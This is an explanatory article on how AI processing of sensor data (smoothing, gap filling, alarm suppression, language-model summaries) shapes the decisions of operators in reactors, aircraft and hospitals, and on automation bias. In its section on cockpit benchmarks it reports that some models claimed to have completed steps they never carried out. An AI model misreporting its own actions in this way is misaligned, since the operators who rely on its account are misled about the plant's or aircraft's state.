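# AI-processed information for operators of safety-critical systems: its hazards and the time left for human decisions

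## From sensor reading to human decision

In many plants, aircraft, hospitals and military command posts, an artificial intelligence (AI) system processes sensor data before the person in charge sees it. The system may leave out readings that look unimportant, merge several readings into one score, or raise an alert. The person then decides what to do, sometimes within minutes. Engineers also apply AI to data from equipment in service to judge whether it is still safe to run. In both settings, a wrong, late or incomplete output can lead a competent person to make a harmful decision.

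### Safety-critical systems

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, defines a system as safety-critical if its failure or malfunction can harm its users, the public or the environment, or have other catastrophic consequences. Its examples include reactor cooling and emergency shutdown, flight control, ventilators, radiation therapy machines, train brakes, refinery control, and military command and control.

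The National Academies define risk by how often a harm occurs and how severe it is, which covers both rare reactor meltdowns and much more frequent car crashes. A system counts as safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates for that use, and this level can differ for the same aircraft in commercial and military service. The required level of safety can be very high. In 2022 the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights, so a person who flew every day would go about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

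These systems also include operators, the people who watch a system while it runs and can act on it, such as control-room operators, pilots, nurses and commanders. Operators prevent a good deal of harm, but they also cause some when they lose track of the situation, overlook the signs of a threat or take the wrong action.

### A reactor with one pump

In a hypothetical reactor, one pump drives the coolant that carries heat away from the core. A sensor measures the coolant pressure every 10 seconds. An AI system uses these readings to score the risk that the pump is failing, and the display shows an alert when the score passes a set threshold. An operator in the control room can shut the reactor down. If cooling starts to fail and nobody acts, the reactor reaches its safety limit 12 minutes later, when it is too late to prevent harm.

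Real power reactors have backup cooling and automatic shutdown systems, and their cores keep producing heat after shutdown. The example omits all of this so that the outcome depends on one sensor, one AI output and one person.

Information passes from the sensor through the AI to the display, and then to the operator, who acts on the reactor. The sensor turns a physical state into a raw reading, a number that no AI has yet filtered, combined or scored. If the pump begins to fail just after a reading, almost 10 seconds pass before the next one can show it. The AI then turns raw readings into an AI output, which is whatever the AI shows in place of the raw readings or beside them (a score, label, alert, ranking or summary). This may take more than one reading, because a single low value could be a flicker in the sensor. Three readings in a row, enough for a crude trend, span 20 seconds.

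The display comes next, and its layout determines whether the operator sees the score and the pressure curve side by side or has to open another screen to find the curve. The operator has to notice the output, work out what it means and decide what to do. The action is the shutdown command, and its effect is a fall in the heat the core produces. Later readings show whether the command worked.

Each of these steps uses part of the reactor's time budget, the 12 minutes between the onset of the hazard and the point at which it is too late to prevent harm. An error in one step can also affect the steps after it. If the AI discards an important reading, the display cannot show it, and the operator can find it only by going back to the raw data.

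### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

An AI that gives alerts can go wrong in two ways. A miss is a real hazard for which the AI gives no alert, such as a failing pump that goes unreported. A false alarm is an alert when there is no hazard, such as a warning about a pump that is working properly. An alert that comes too late for the operator to act is as useless as a miss, though it does not count as one under this definition.

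Better engineering can make both errors rarer but is unlikely to remove them. The AI is usually machine learning, software that learns a pattern from past examples. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make its errors on those examples small. The errors seldom reach zero, and a model with no errors on old data can still err on new data. For this reason the National Academies treat such models' predictions as always approximate and uncertain. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, an error rate of 5 percent counts as excellent. Established safety methods can bring the failure rates of critical subsystems below one in a billion. These figures measure somewhat different things, a share of images and a rate of equipment failure, but the gap between them is enormous, and the study concludes that statistical learning alone essentially cannot close it.

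Designers can adjust the balance between missed failures and false alarms by changing the reactor's alert threshold. If they lower it, the AI will catch more real failures but also show the operator more false alarms. Raising it has the opposite effect.

The share of alerts that are false depends heavily on the base rate, which is how often the hazard is present in the cases the AI assesses. At the reactor, each new reading is a case, and the AI scores 8,640 a day, or more than three million a year. If the pump starts to fail once in several years, nearly every reading comes from a healthy pump. An AI that raised a false alarm at one reading in 100,000 would then do so about 30 times a year, while real failures would average less than one a year. Engineers who quote a "false-alarm rate" may mean the share of hazard-free cases in which the AI raises an alert, which is tiny here, or the share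 of alerts that are false, which is what the operator experiences and is nearly all of them here.

### Four stages at which automation can help

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives engineers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It has four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate one stage heavily and leave the next to a person. The table applies the stages to the reactor, and each row adds to the one above.

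| Stage | What a machine could do at the reactor | What remains for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Measure the pressure every 10 seconds and put it on a screen | Interpret the readings, decide, act |
| Analysing information | Turn the readings into a risk score and an alert | Decide whether to shut down, and do it |
| Choosing an action | Recommend a shutdown | Accept or reject the advice, and act |
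| Carrying out the action | Shut the reactor down | Supervise, and intervene if the design allows it |

The invented reactor has automation at only the first two stages, so its AI is decision support, a system that informs or advises a person who keeps the authority to decide. Many practitioners want AI to stay in that role. Flight Safety Foundation's *Data and AI for Operational Safety* (2026) summarises a forum of about 240 aviation professionals, where participants consistently rejected AI as a decision-maker in safety management.

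Even when a person has the authority to decide, analysis at the second stage already shapes the decision. Suppose the pressure in a reactor drops slightly. In the AI's training data, such drops mostly followed harmless valve adjustments, so the score stays low and no alert appears. The operator has other screens to watch and does not open the pressure curve. The reactor keeps running, formally by the operator's choice, although the operator never considered a shutdown.

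A high score gives the operator a reason to consider a shutdown, but it doesn't show which readings produced it or whether a faulty sensor could have. The operator's task has partly shifted from judging whether the pump is failing to judging whether to believe the score, which requires different knowledge. Parasuraman and colleagues made the general point in their abstract that automation changes human activity rather than simply replacing it. Whoever set the alert threshold, perhaps a year earlier and in another building, had already decided how much evidence of failure is needed before anyone is told.

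An operator who has the pressure curve next to the score, and time to read it, can still overrule the AI. This safeguard weakens under automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated output, or on the absence of one, instead of checking the evidence oneself. Doing without the AI's analysis would not be sensible, because an operator judging every pressure reading unaided would see 72 of them in 12 minutes and several thousand in an ordinary day, almost all of them uneventful.

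### Live display and in-service analysis

The same data can inform two different decisions. An operator uses a reactor's pressure readings on a live display to decide within minutes whether to shut down. Engineers can take weeks to study a year of stored readings and decide whether the pump is wearing out and whether it can keep running until its next overhaul. This second use is called in-service analysis, which means using data from equipment already in operation to judge whether it is still safe and what should change.

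In April 2026, the industrial technology company Honeywell began selling Experion Operations Assistant, an AI system for live use in control rooms, after trials with the oil companies Chevron and TotalEnergies. The assistant combines historical and live plant data to forecast trouble before ordinary alarms go off. It also uses language models, which are AI systems that work with text, and gives recommendations to operators, as Express Computer reported in *Honeywell launches AI-powered Experion Operations Assistant*. It works at the second stage and partly at the third, and the operator still chooses and acts.

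The predictions in the trials came on average 5 to 10 minutes before the alarm would have, according to Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology*. Honeywell (2025) had earlier announced the trial at TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, as a way to quicker and better-informed decisions. Preliminary results from one unit there, which DQIndia published in *Honeywell and TotalEnergies pilot AI-assisted control room*, were five forecast events, on average 12 minutes ahead of an alarm. (Those 12 minutes end at an alarm. The invented reactor's 12 minutes end at its safety limit, and the match is a coincidence.)

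Several minutes' warning would be valuable to control room operators. However, the figures come from the companies that make and use the product, and five successful forecasts cannot show how often the assistant misses real events or gives false warnings. Also, if a forecast arrives before the alarm, the readings that trigger the alarm are still within their limits, so the operator may have little besides the AI output to act on.

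Nuclear inspection is a good example of in-service analysis. Technicians send ultrasound into steel parts and record the echoes, and analysts search the recordings for signs of cracks. They examine, among other parts, the penetrations in the upper head of the reactor vessel, where tubes pass through the steel. The work is tiring. EPRI Journal (2025), the magazine of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), cites an estimate that reviewing the data for a single penetration takes about 90 minutes. The estimate comes from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory that does research for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

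PNNL is evaluating an AI tool that screens ultrasonic data and flags the most important signals. PNNL (2026) says inspectors could then "focus only on the relevant data", and expects this to cut inspection time significantly and shorten plant shutdowns. Some automation of this sort is already routine. Elen, Prowant and colleagues (2025) noted that automated analysis helps inspectors examine steam generators with eddy-current testing, which finds flaws by the way they disturb electric currents in the metal. They judged machine learning nearly able to pass the performance tests for ultrasonic inspection of vessel-head penetrations.

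How strongly the tool steers the inspector depends on its design. In a technical brief, EPRI describes a simple version that flags a region of the data, where the inspector still has to find the suspicious signal, and a more detailed version that draws a box around the signal. EPRI prefers the second, although it requires a more complex model and training data that people have marked up in more detail.

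In both versions the unmarked data are the greater worry. If the tool overlooks a crack and the inspector skips that stretch of data, the crack is missed without anyone having judged it, even though an inspector signs the result. The inspector could review everything anyway, but that would lose much of the promised time saving. EPRI expects AI assistance to reduce missed flaws, since tired people miss things. This is plausible, though EPRI itself develops such a tool. Evaluators can check the claim by counting misses on components with known defects, whereas in a running plant an overlooked crack may stay hidden until the next inspection or until the part fails. PNNL's *The Nuclear Materials Check-Up* describes a library of hundreds of nuclear components and samples, many with fabricated flaws, which the laboratory manages for the regulator.

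Engineers doing in-service analysis have time that the reactor's operator lacks. They can repeat a measurement, ask a colleague or send for older records. They still work under pressure, because an idle plant earns nothing, and faster analysis can add to that pressure. The Flight Safety Foundation lists this among the challenges for aviation, where the people who evaluate and act on findings have to keep pace when AI produces them more quickly.

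## How AI processing changes what the operator sees

A pressure reading can pass through up to seven processing steps before it reaches the operator's screen. Few systems use all seven, the order varies, and engineers used several of them long before AI. Each step makes the data easier to use, usually by leaving something out, and the operator often cannot tell from the result what was removed.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What the operator can lose |
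|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | Jumpy readings | A steady curve | Short events, and time |
| Filling gaps | Readings with some missing | A complete series | The fact that a reading is missing |
| Combining sensors | Several readings | One value | Disagreement between sensors |
| Scoring anomalies | Readings and a model of normal operation | One number | The cause and direction of the change |
| Applying a threshold | A score | An alert or no alert | How close the score came |
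| Ranking or suppressing alarms | All active alarms | A short, ordered list | Alarms that rank low or disappear |
| Summarising in words | Readings, alarms and records | Sentences | Exact values and times (and the text may add errors) |

### Smoothing

Sensor readings jump about even when the pressure is steady. To calm the curve, software can display a weighted average of new and old values. A common method is exponential smoothing:

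y(t) = a·x(t) + (1 − a)·y(t − 1)

Here x(t) is the newest raw reading, y(t) is the displayed value, y(t − 1) is the previous displayed value, and a is the weight of the newest reading, between 0 and 1. With a = 0.1, the displayed value is one tenth of the new reading plus nine tenths of the previous displayed value. If the random errors in successive readings are independent, this smoothing reduces their scatter to about 23 percent of its original size.

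The cost is delay. On a steady ramp, the reading changes by the same amount r each time, so x(t) = r·t. Once the filter has settled, the display follows the same ramp, but L readings late, so y(t) = r·(t − L). Putting this into the formula and dividing by r gives

t − L = a·t + (1 − a)·(t − 1 − L)

The terms in t cancel, leaving L = (1 − a)·(1 + L), so L = (1 − a)/a. With a = 0.1, the lag is nine readings. At one reading every 10 seconds, the displayed trend is 90 seconds behind the pressure.

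Suppose the normal pressure at the invented reactor is 100 and falls by 3 points a minute once the pump begins to fail. The raw reading reaches 90 after 200 seconds, when the smoothed curve still shows 94. The curve reaches 90 at 290 seconds, so an operator who waits for it loses an eighth of the 12-minute time budget. The sensor's own electronics may also smooth the reading before the AI does, and engineers at different companies may have chosen the two settings. If the settings are the same, the two lags add up to three minutes when the pressure changes steadily.

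Smoothing also shrinks short events. A drop of 10 points that lasts for one reading appears as a drop of 1 point, which is helpful if the sensor flickered but harmful if the pump really faltered. Designers can shorten the lag by choosing a larger value of a, but more of the scatter remains. At a = 0.5, the lag is 10 seconds and 58 percent of the scatter remains. Filters that also estimate the slope can remove the lag on a steady ramp, but they let more scatter through and overshoot when the ramp ends.

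### Filling gaps

When a sensor reading fails to arrive, software can show the gap, repeat the last value or estimate the missing value from other sensors. Suppose the cable to the pressure sensor breaks just as the pump begins to fail, and the software repeats the last value, 100. Five minutes later the real pressure is 85, but the display still shows 100 and does not indicate that the reading is five minutes old.

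A trained model can make a more sophisticated estimate and still be wrong in the same direction. The National Academies describe neural networks that learn to predict one part of an image, a sentence or a trajectory from the rest, and can then fill in the hidden part of a picture with something plausible. Nearly all of a reactor's records come from healthy operation, so a plausible value is nearly always a healthy one. If the pump's speed and the coolant temperature have not yet changed, such a model will put the missing pressure close to 100.

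A sensor can also fail while still sending numbers. A check for impossible values will catch a negative pressure, but not a sensor frozen at 100. Readings from a working sensor vary slightly, so a minute without any variation is a good sign that the sensor has frozen. The check for variation has to run on raw readings, because smoothing removes much of the variation.

Missing data can themselves be evidence, since a fire that damages a pump may also burn through its sensor cable. But the operator may not be able to see that anything is missing. The *Data Safety Guidance* of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (2025), a professional network for safety engineers, lists an incident in which Excel silently deleted Covid-19 test results. Marking the gap or greying out the value would at least prompt a reactor operator to look for another source.

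Even without AI, a display can show an inference in place of a measurement. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened, as designed, when the pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose. It then failed to close when the pressure fell, and coolant escaped. A light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the valve the command to close, not the valve's actual position. The operators believed the valve was closed and did not heed other signs that it was open, and the leak continued for more than two hours.

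Emergency pumps had started automatically. The operators, who were watching the water level in one tank, feared that the system was overfilling and cut their flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core lost its water cover and suffered severe damage, which the full flow would have prevented even with a valve stuck open.

The light was one of several causes, along with poor training, inadequate procedures and a badly designed control room. A similar valve had stuck open in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators shut a second valve behind it after about 20 minutes, but nobody passed the lesson on to other plants. The light correctly showed the command, but people expected it to show the valve's position. A pressure value filled in by AI can mislead in the same way, because it is a correct record of an estimate but the operator expects a measurement.

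### Combining sensors

The invented reactor has one pressure sensor, but a real designer would add more because redundant sensing is a standard way to reduce risk. With three sensors, software can display their average or their median (the middle value). If two sensors read 100 and the third reads 85, the average is 95 and the median is 100.

The median is the better choice if the third sensor is broken. But if the other two have frozen and the third is right, the median hides the only true reading, and software that discards outliers may then label the working sensor as faulty. An operator can't tell from the three readings alone which has happened, but can see that the sensors disagree. A display that shows only a single combined value hides that disagreement. Sensors that work on different physical principles offer more protection, because one cause is less likely to disable them all in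 the same way.

Combining readings can also add information. At Three Mile Island, the control room showed the pressure and temperature of the coolant, but nothing on the panel showed directly that the two values together meant the water was turning to steam. Software that compared them and displayed the margin to boiling would have given the operators information they badly needed.

*NuHF Claw* (2026) describes a system for nuclear control rooms in which a neural network reads 33 plant parameters from a simulator, diagnoses the event that caused the problem, and triggers the software that supports the operator's procedures. The paper argues that this eliminates human errors in manual diagnosis, but it moves the risk of error to the network, and a wrong diagnosis could lead the operator into the wrong procedure.

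A designer can reduce this risk by allowing the AI to report that it has no good answer. In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026), the AI must choose its diagnosis from twelve options, including "sensor fault", "compound fault" and "unknown".

### Scoring anomalies

An anomaly score measures how far the current readings are from normal operation. In a simple version, the software subtracts the normal pressure from the reading, ignores the sign and divides by the usual scatter. If normal pressure is 100 and the scatter is 1, readings of 97 and 103 both score 3, although they may call for opposite actions. A sensor stuck at 100 scores 0, which indicates normal operation.

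Such a score measures how unusual a state is, not how dangerous it is. A harmless new operating mode can score high, while a slow decline can score low if the software keeps updating the baseline it uses for comparison. Suppose wear lowers the pressure by 1 point a month and the software compares each reading with the average of the past week. Each reading is then only about 0.1 points below that average, even though the pressure falls by 12 points in a year.

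Machine-learning scores can capture much subtler patterns but are harder for engineers to check. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by the consultancy Adelard for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, notes that current AI applications generally have no specification of how they should behave, and that the way they reach their outputs is opaque. Both problems make it very difficult to work out in advance which hazards these applications create. Testing helps, but *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), an earlier study for the same regulator, illustrates how defects can lie between test cases and so escape even robust testing.

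### Thresholds and the base rate

If the alert threshold is 80, scores of 79 and 5 look the same to an operator who sees only alerts.

The probability that an alert is correct depends on how common failures are. Suppose an AI assesses 10,000 operating periods from a group of identical reactors, and a pump failure is developing in 20 of those periods. The AI detects 90 percent of these failures and raises a false alarm in 2 percent of the periods without one.

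| | Failure developing | No failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 18 | about 200 | about 218 |
| No alert | 2 | about 9,780 | about 9,782 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

About 218 alerts occur, and 18 of them, or about 8 percent, are real. Engineers call this share the precision. The AI detects 90 percent of real failures, a share called the recall. Its accuracy, the share of all periods that it classifies correctly, is 98 percent. Accuracy is misleading for rare hazards, because a system that never gave an alert would be 99.8 percent accurate in this example but would miss all 20 failures.

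The alerts are still useful. An alert raises the chance of a developing failure from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 12, which easily justifies checking the raw readings but might not justify a shutdown. For half of the alerts to be real at the same recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2 percent to about 0.18 percent. Raising the alert threshold would lower the rate, but the system would alert later and miss more failures.

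The mix of healthy and faulty cases in published trials is often very different from that in a working plant. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) tested a language-model assistant that monitors the condition of machines. In 20 tests on mostly healthy signals, it gave one false alarm and one redundant one. The paper calls this 5 percent false-alarm rate significantly better than that of existing systems, but one event in 20 is compatible with a true rate from well under 1 percent to about 25 percent. In another experiment, on annotated data with more frequent faults, 75 percent of the assistant's alarms were meaningful. The paper cautions that existing systems would probably also do better on such data, and that running the assistant longer on healthy machines would produce more false alarms.

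### What "90 percent" means

When failures are rare, an alert from an AI that is 90 percent accurate can have less than a 2 percent chance of being true. Suppose a pump is failing in 20 of 10,000 periods, and the AI is right about 90 percent of failing pumps and 90 percent of healthy ones. It then gives 18 true alerts and 998 false ones. A supplier might still describe this AI as 90 percent accurate, and an operator might reasonably conclude that each alert has a 90 percent chance of being true.

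The operator needs a calibrated score. A score is calibrated if about 90 percent of the cases the AI scores at 90 percent turn out to be real failures, and likewise for every other value. Evaluators check this by grouping past cases by score and counting the failures in each group. This is difficult when failures are rare, because 20 failures spread over ten groups leave an average of only two per group.

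A score can lose its calibration when the AI moves from training to service. Developers often train on a set with many failures, since a model learns little from 20 failing pumps among 10,000. Suppose half of the training cases are failures and the score is well calibrated on them. A score of 90 percent then means odds of 9 to 1 in favour of failure. In service, the odds before any evidence are 20 to 9,980 instead of 1 to 1. If failing and healthy pumps otherwise look the same as they did in training, the correct odds are 9 × 20/9,980, or about 0.018 to 1. The display shows 90 percent when the real chance of failure is below 2 percent. Developers can correct for this if they know the base rate in service, and they should repeat the calibration check on service data.

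A score can be well calibrated without being useful. In this example, an AI that gave every period a score of 0.2 percent would be perfectly calibrated, but the operator could not use its scores to decide which pump to check.

### Ranking and suppressing alarms

One fault can set off many alarms. In the first minutes of the Three Mile Island accident, more than 100 went off, and the control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that recorded them fell more than two hours behind and at one point jammed. Some of the key indicators were on the back of the control panel. Operators miss information among so many alarms even though the system has removed none of it, which is a strong argument for filtering.

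Alarm software usually groups related alarms, treating one as the cause and hiding the others as its consequences, then ranks what remains by urgency. Engineers can write the rules for this, or a model can learn from past alarms which ones tend to occur together. Either way, the software depends on assumptions about what normally happens. Since valve adjustments at the invented reactor often cause harmless pressure drops, its software might hide low-pressure alarms for five minutes after any valve movement. If the pump begins to fail just after an adjustment, the alarm could stay hidden for up to five of the operator's 12 minutes.

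Software that looks for a single cause may also hide the second of two independent faults by treating it as a consequence of the first. Similarly, the training of the operators at Three Mile Island did not prepare them for accidents in which two systems fail independently.

In the base-rate example, a filter that removed nine in ten of the false alerts and one in ten of the real ones would leave about 16 real alerts and 20 false ones. The share of real alerts would rise from 8 to about 45 percent, but the number of failures that never reach the operator would also rise, from two to about four. Whether the filter is worthwhile depends on how much harm a miss causes and whether operators would have acted on the alerts it removed.

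Designers can judge such a filter only if they know what it hid, so the plant has to keep the suppressed alarms and the raw readings. Much of the data useful for analysing the Three Mile Island accident survived by luck, because the reactor's supplier had never removed a temporary recorder it installed for the plant's start-up.

### Summaries written by language models

A language model can turn readings, alarms and procedures into sentences. One possible nuclear use that Adelard lists is summarising plant data in response to operators' queries. Yamani, Jackson and colleagues describe a chat interface that operators could ask for the plant's status instead of collecting the values by hand.

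Even an accurate sentence leaves a lot out. One minute into the pump failure, when the pressure is 97, a model might describe it as "slightly below normal". This is true, but it omits that the pressure has fallen 3 points in a minute and would reach the reactor's safety limit 11 minutes later. "Slightly" is also a judgement that the operator cannot check without the number.

Language models can also produce false statements that sound plausible, which researchers call hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that the usual training objectives would lead to such errors even if the training data contained none. In one example, a model was asked to give a date only if it knew the answer, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Lybeck, Yadav and colleagues, also at Idaho National Laboratory, add that repeating the same prompt can produce different responses.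 Two operators who ask the same question about the same plant could therefore receive different answers.

Evidence from working control rooms is scarce, and most numbers come from written tests and simulators. *PS-HalluBench* (Chowdhury, Rahman and Li, 2026) tested ten language models on 200 questions about electric power grids, without calculators or other tools. The models answered 39 percent correctly overall, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, answered 73.5 percent correctly. On questions about which operating limits a grid was violating, the average was 22 percent. GPT-5.4 scored 62.5 percent on these and took a median of more than three minutes to respond.

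The average is low partly because several of the models are small and the researchers made the questions hard on purpose. Many of the limit questions also required the model to calculate the state of the grid first, which summarizing measured values would not require. The results on missing data are harder to discount. The models were right 78 percent of the time when a question contained enough information, but 41 percent of the time when essential information was missing and the correct response was to say so. In the remaining cases with missing information, they gave an answer that the data could not support. The prompts did not encourage them to decline, so better instructions might help. Chowdhury and colleagues also found that GPT-5.4 improved significantly when they gave it a numerical solver or verified information about the network.

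*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated cockpit in which a model reads instruments and operates switches while a notional pilot flies. The 73 emergency tasks cover two light aircraft, and each of 12 models attempted every task three times. A run succeeded if the model met every goal without breaking a safety rule. The best model, GPT-5.6-sol, succeeded in 72.6 percent of its runs but completed only 53.4 percent of the tasks in all three attempts. The weakest model succeeded in 12.3 percent of its runs.

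Two thirds of the failed runs achieved the critical goals but left some other required item undone, so most failures were less serious than the headline figures suggest. The models also worked without the aircraft's emergency procedures, which a real crew would have. But some of the errors would mislead a person who relied on the model's account. One model judged an active electrical fire warning to be left over from a fire that was already out. In other runs, models reported completing steps that they had never carried out. Much like the operators at Three Mile Island, a pilot who read such a report would have a message about an action but no evidence of its result.

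Models do better on simpler tasks. *Hand by Hand* (2025) tested a flight-training assistant, built on OpenAI's older GPT-4o, that reads flight data and generates instructions for the trainee. Its output was wrong for 4.4 percent of the records from normal flight and 7.2 percent of those from abnormal flight, when a trainee most needs correct advice.

Results from the largest commercial models may not apply to a nuclear plant, because data rules often forbid utilities from sending plant information to outside servers. Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, therefore tested a model small enough to run on one workstation. They used 14 past US Nuclear Regulatory Commission exams on engineering fundamentals. Human candidates needed 80 percent to pass. The model initially scored 52 percent and passed none.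 After further training, and with access to reference handbooks, it averaged just under 80 percent and passed eight. The exams do not cover emergency procedures or the details of any particular plant.

*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) reports an encouraging demonstration in which a language model received 31 simultaneous measurements from a test facility. The model correctly attributed zero power output to fully inserted control rods rather than an equipment fault. It also flagged inconsistent data that the researchers had injected, such as negative flow rates. However, a negative flow rate is easy to spot, and a sensor frozen at a normal value would be a much harder test.

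One way to reduce errors is to give the language model less to do. Engineers at Argonne National Laboratory leave the diagnosis to a tool that uses plant data and physics-based models, and use a language model to help present the result clearly to operators, according to Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*. *Automating Cause-Effect Specification with Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models* (2026) took a similar approach at a small process plant. The model received only the fault, the equipment concerned and the required action. A qualitative check of its explanations found no invented equipment or failure modes, but gave no error rate. The explanations also described faults defined in advance, which is easier than describing a plant in trouble.

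Restricting the model in this way limits what it can add but does not correct errors in the data it receives. If the pressure sensor has frozen at 100, even a faithful summary will describe the pressure as normal. To catch the error, the operator needs to see either when the sensor's value last changed or an independent measurement of the pressure.

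## How operators rely on what the display tells them

An operator may follow an AI output even when the next screen shows evidence against it. This automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the operator does nothing because no alert came. At the invented reactor, for example, an operator might overlook a failing pump because the risk score is low. In an error of commission, the operator follows a wrong output, such as by shutting the reactor down on a high risk score alone while the pressure curve is flat and normal.

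Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, count an operator's mistaken trust in a display as automation bias only if the operator could have recognised the contrary evidence, given the expertise the job requires. If a reactor's only pressure sensor has frozen and nothing else looks wrong, trusting the display is not automation bias. Nor is it automation bias if the operator has no time to check. Their example is Lavender, an Israeli military system that produced lists of potential targets during the war in Gaza, where analysts reportedly spent only seconds on some of them. If the analysts had no time to verify a target, Jovchevski and colleagues argue, the resulting deaths came from wrongful use of the system and not from automation bias. A better display would help little in such a case, because the fault lies in how the organisation set up the work.

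### How often people make these errors

Some of the largest effects come from simulations. In a 1992 experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, pilots faced a simulated engine fire, and an automated checklist advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters of them did so, compared with one quarter of pilots using a traditional checklist.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews similar results from medicine. In one experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists, from 81 to 25 percent among moderately experienced ones and from 82 to 46 percent among the very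 experienced. Long experience therefore offered only partial protection. The experiment cannot show how large the effect is in a clinic, because no patient depended on the ratings and the error rate was far higher than that of systems in use.

An AI that fails to flag a problem can mislead people as badly as one that gives wrong advice. Ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71 percent without AI and 39 percent with it. The study was small and contained unusually many AI errors, but it suggests a risk for any system that rarely raises an alert, such as the reactor's AI, which raises none at nearly all of its 8,640 daily readings. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, the effect is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that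 a case is normal.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, studied both errors in 120 final-year medical students who used a simulated prescribing system. Jovchevski and colleagues report that, in the simpler scenarios, wrong decision support increased omission errors by 33 percent and commission errors by 66 percent compared with no support. One reason was that the students looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake. Such errors can also reach patients. In a study that *Black Box Warning* cites, clinicians accepted wrong automated diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, in a quarter of cases, and 10 percent of cases led to unnecessary drugs.

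*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias in pathology, describes a stricter measure that gives lower figures because it counts only the cases in which a person first judges correctly and then switches to a wrong AI output. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* reports a rate of 6 percent in one study of a diagnostic system, and the rate was about 7 percent in a pathology experiment conducted partly under time pressure. The pathology figure is a share of all assisted judgements, including those where the AI was right, so it is not comparable with the mammography results, which cover only wrong suggestions.

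Motivation also affects the results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave paid online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies that gave experts a realistic task from their own field found much weaker bias, or none. The survey concludes that much of the bias in earlier studies could come from participants with no incentive to review the AI's advice properly. This is a good reason for caution about experiments with online workers, but it does not explain the results for pilots and radiologists, who were experts working in their own fields.

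A more accurate AI can make automation bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of the US Military Academy and the general public, cites a 2016 review which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An operator who has seen the risk score prove right for a year has little reason to open the pressure curve and little practice at catching a wrong score. The more accurate AI may still be safer overall. Suppose that in 10,000 cases one AI makes 100 errors and its wary operators catch 60, while another makes 10 and its trusting operators catch only 2. Then 40 errors get through with the first AI and 8 with the second.

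### Four explanations

Researchers disagree about why people follow wrong outputs. The main explanations overlap, but each predicts a different pattern of errors.

| Explanation | What goes wrong | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Limited attention | Other tasks leave too little attention for checking | Errors rise with the number of tasks |
| Mental shortcut | The operator uses the output to save the effort of looking for evidence | Errors fall when checking gets easier, whatever the operator thinks of the AI |
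| Excess trust | The operator believes the AI is more reliable than it is | Errors fall when the operator learns the AI's true accuracy |
| Deference | The operator sees the contrary evidence but gives the AI's judgement more weight | Operators abandon correct judgements they have already made, and do so less when the same advice comes from a person |

Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a widely cited review, explains both problems mainly in terms of attention. It found that people monitor automation poorly when manual tasks compete for their attention, and that practice alone does not prevent this. However, divided attention cannot be the whole explanation, because later evidence cited by Jovchevski and colleagues shows automation bias in people with only one task, such as looking for cancer on a scan.

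Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that people who thought computers made better decisions than humans were only slightly more likely to follow wrong advice. In their earlier work, where all the relevant data were easy to see, the same belief strongly predicted compliance. This suggests that trust matters most when checking is easy, and that saving effort matters more when the operator has to search for the evidence. An operator with the pressure curve beside the score might trust the score and ignore the curve, while one who has to open three screens to find the curve might not bother.

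People can also keep trusting an automated aid despite evidence that should reduce their trust. Dzindolet and colleagues found that most people expected an automated aid to outperform a human one by a wide margin. When the researchers explained why the aid might err, participants trusted it more, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had.

Studies conflict on whether people defer more to an AI than to a human expert. Klingbeil and colleagues had participants in a game predict whether another player would cooperate. Among those who thought the other player very likely to refuse, 6 percent cooperated without advice and 44 percent did so when told that an AI recommended it. The same advice had no significant effect when attributed to a human expert. But in an experiment that Sánchez cites, wrong advice reduced doctors' diagnostic accuracy about equally whether they thought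 it came from an AI or a human expert. Perhaps people defer specifically to machines when predicting a stranger's behaviour, while doctors facing an uncertain diagnosis defer to any source that seems knowledgeable.

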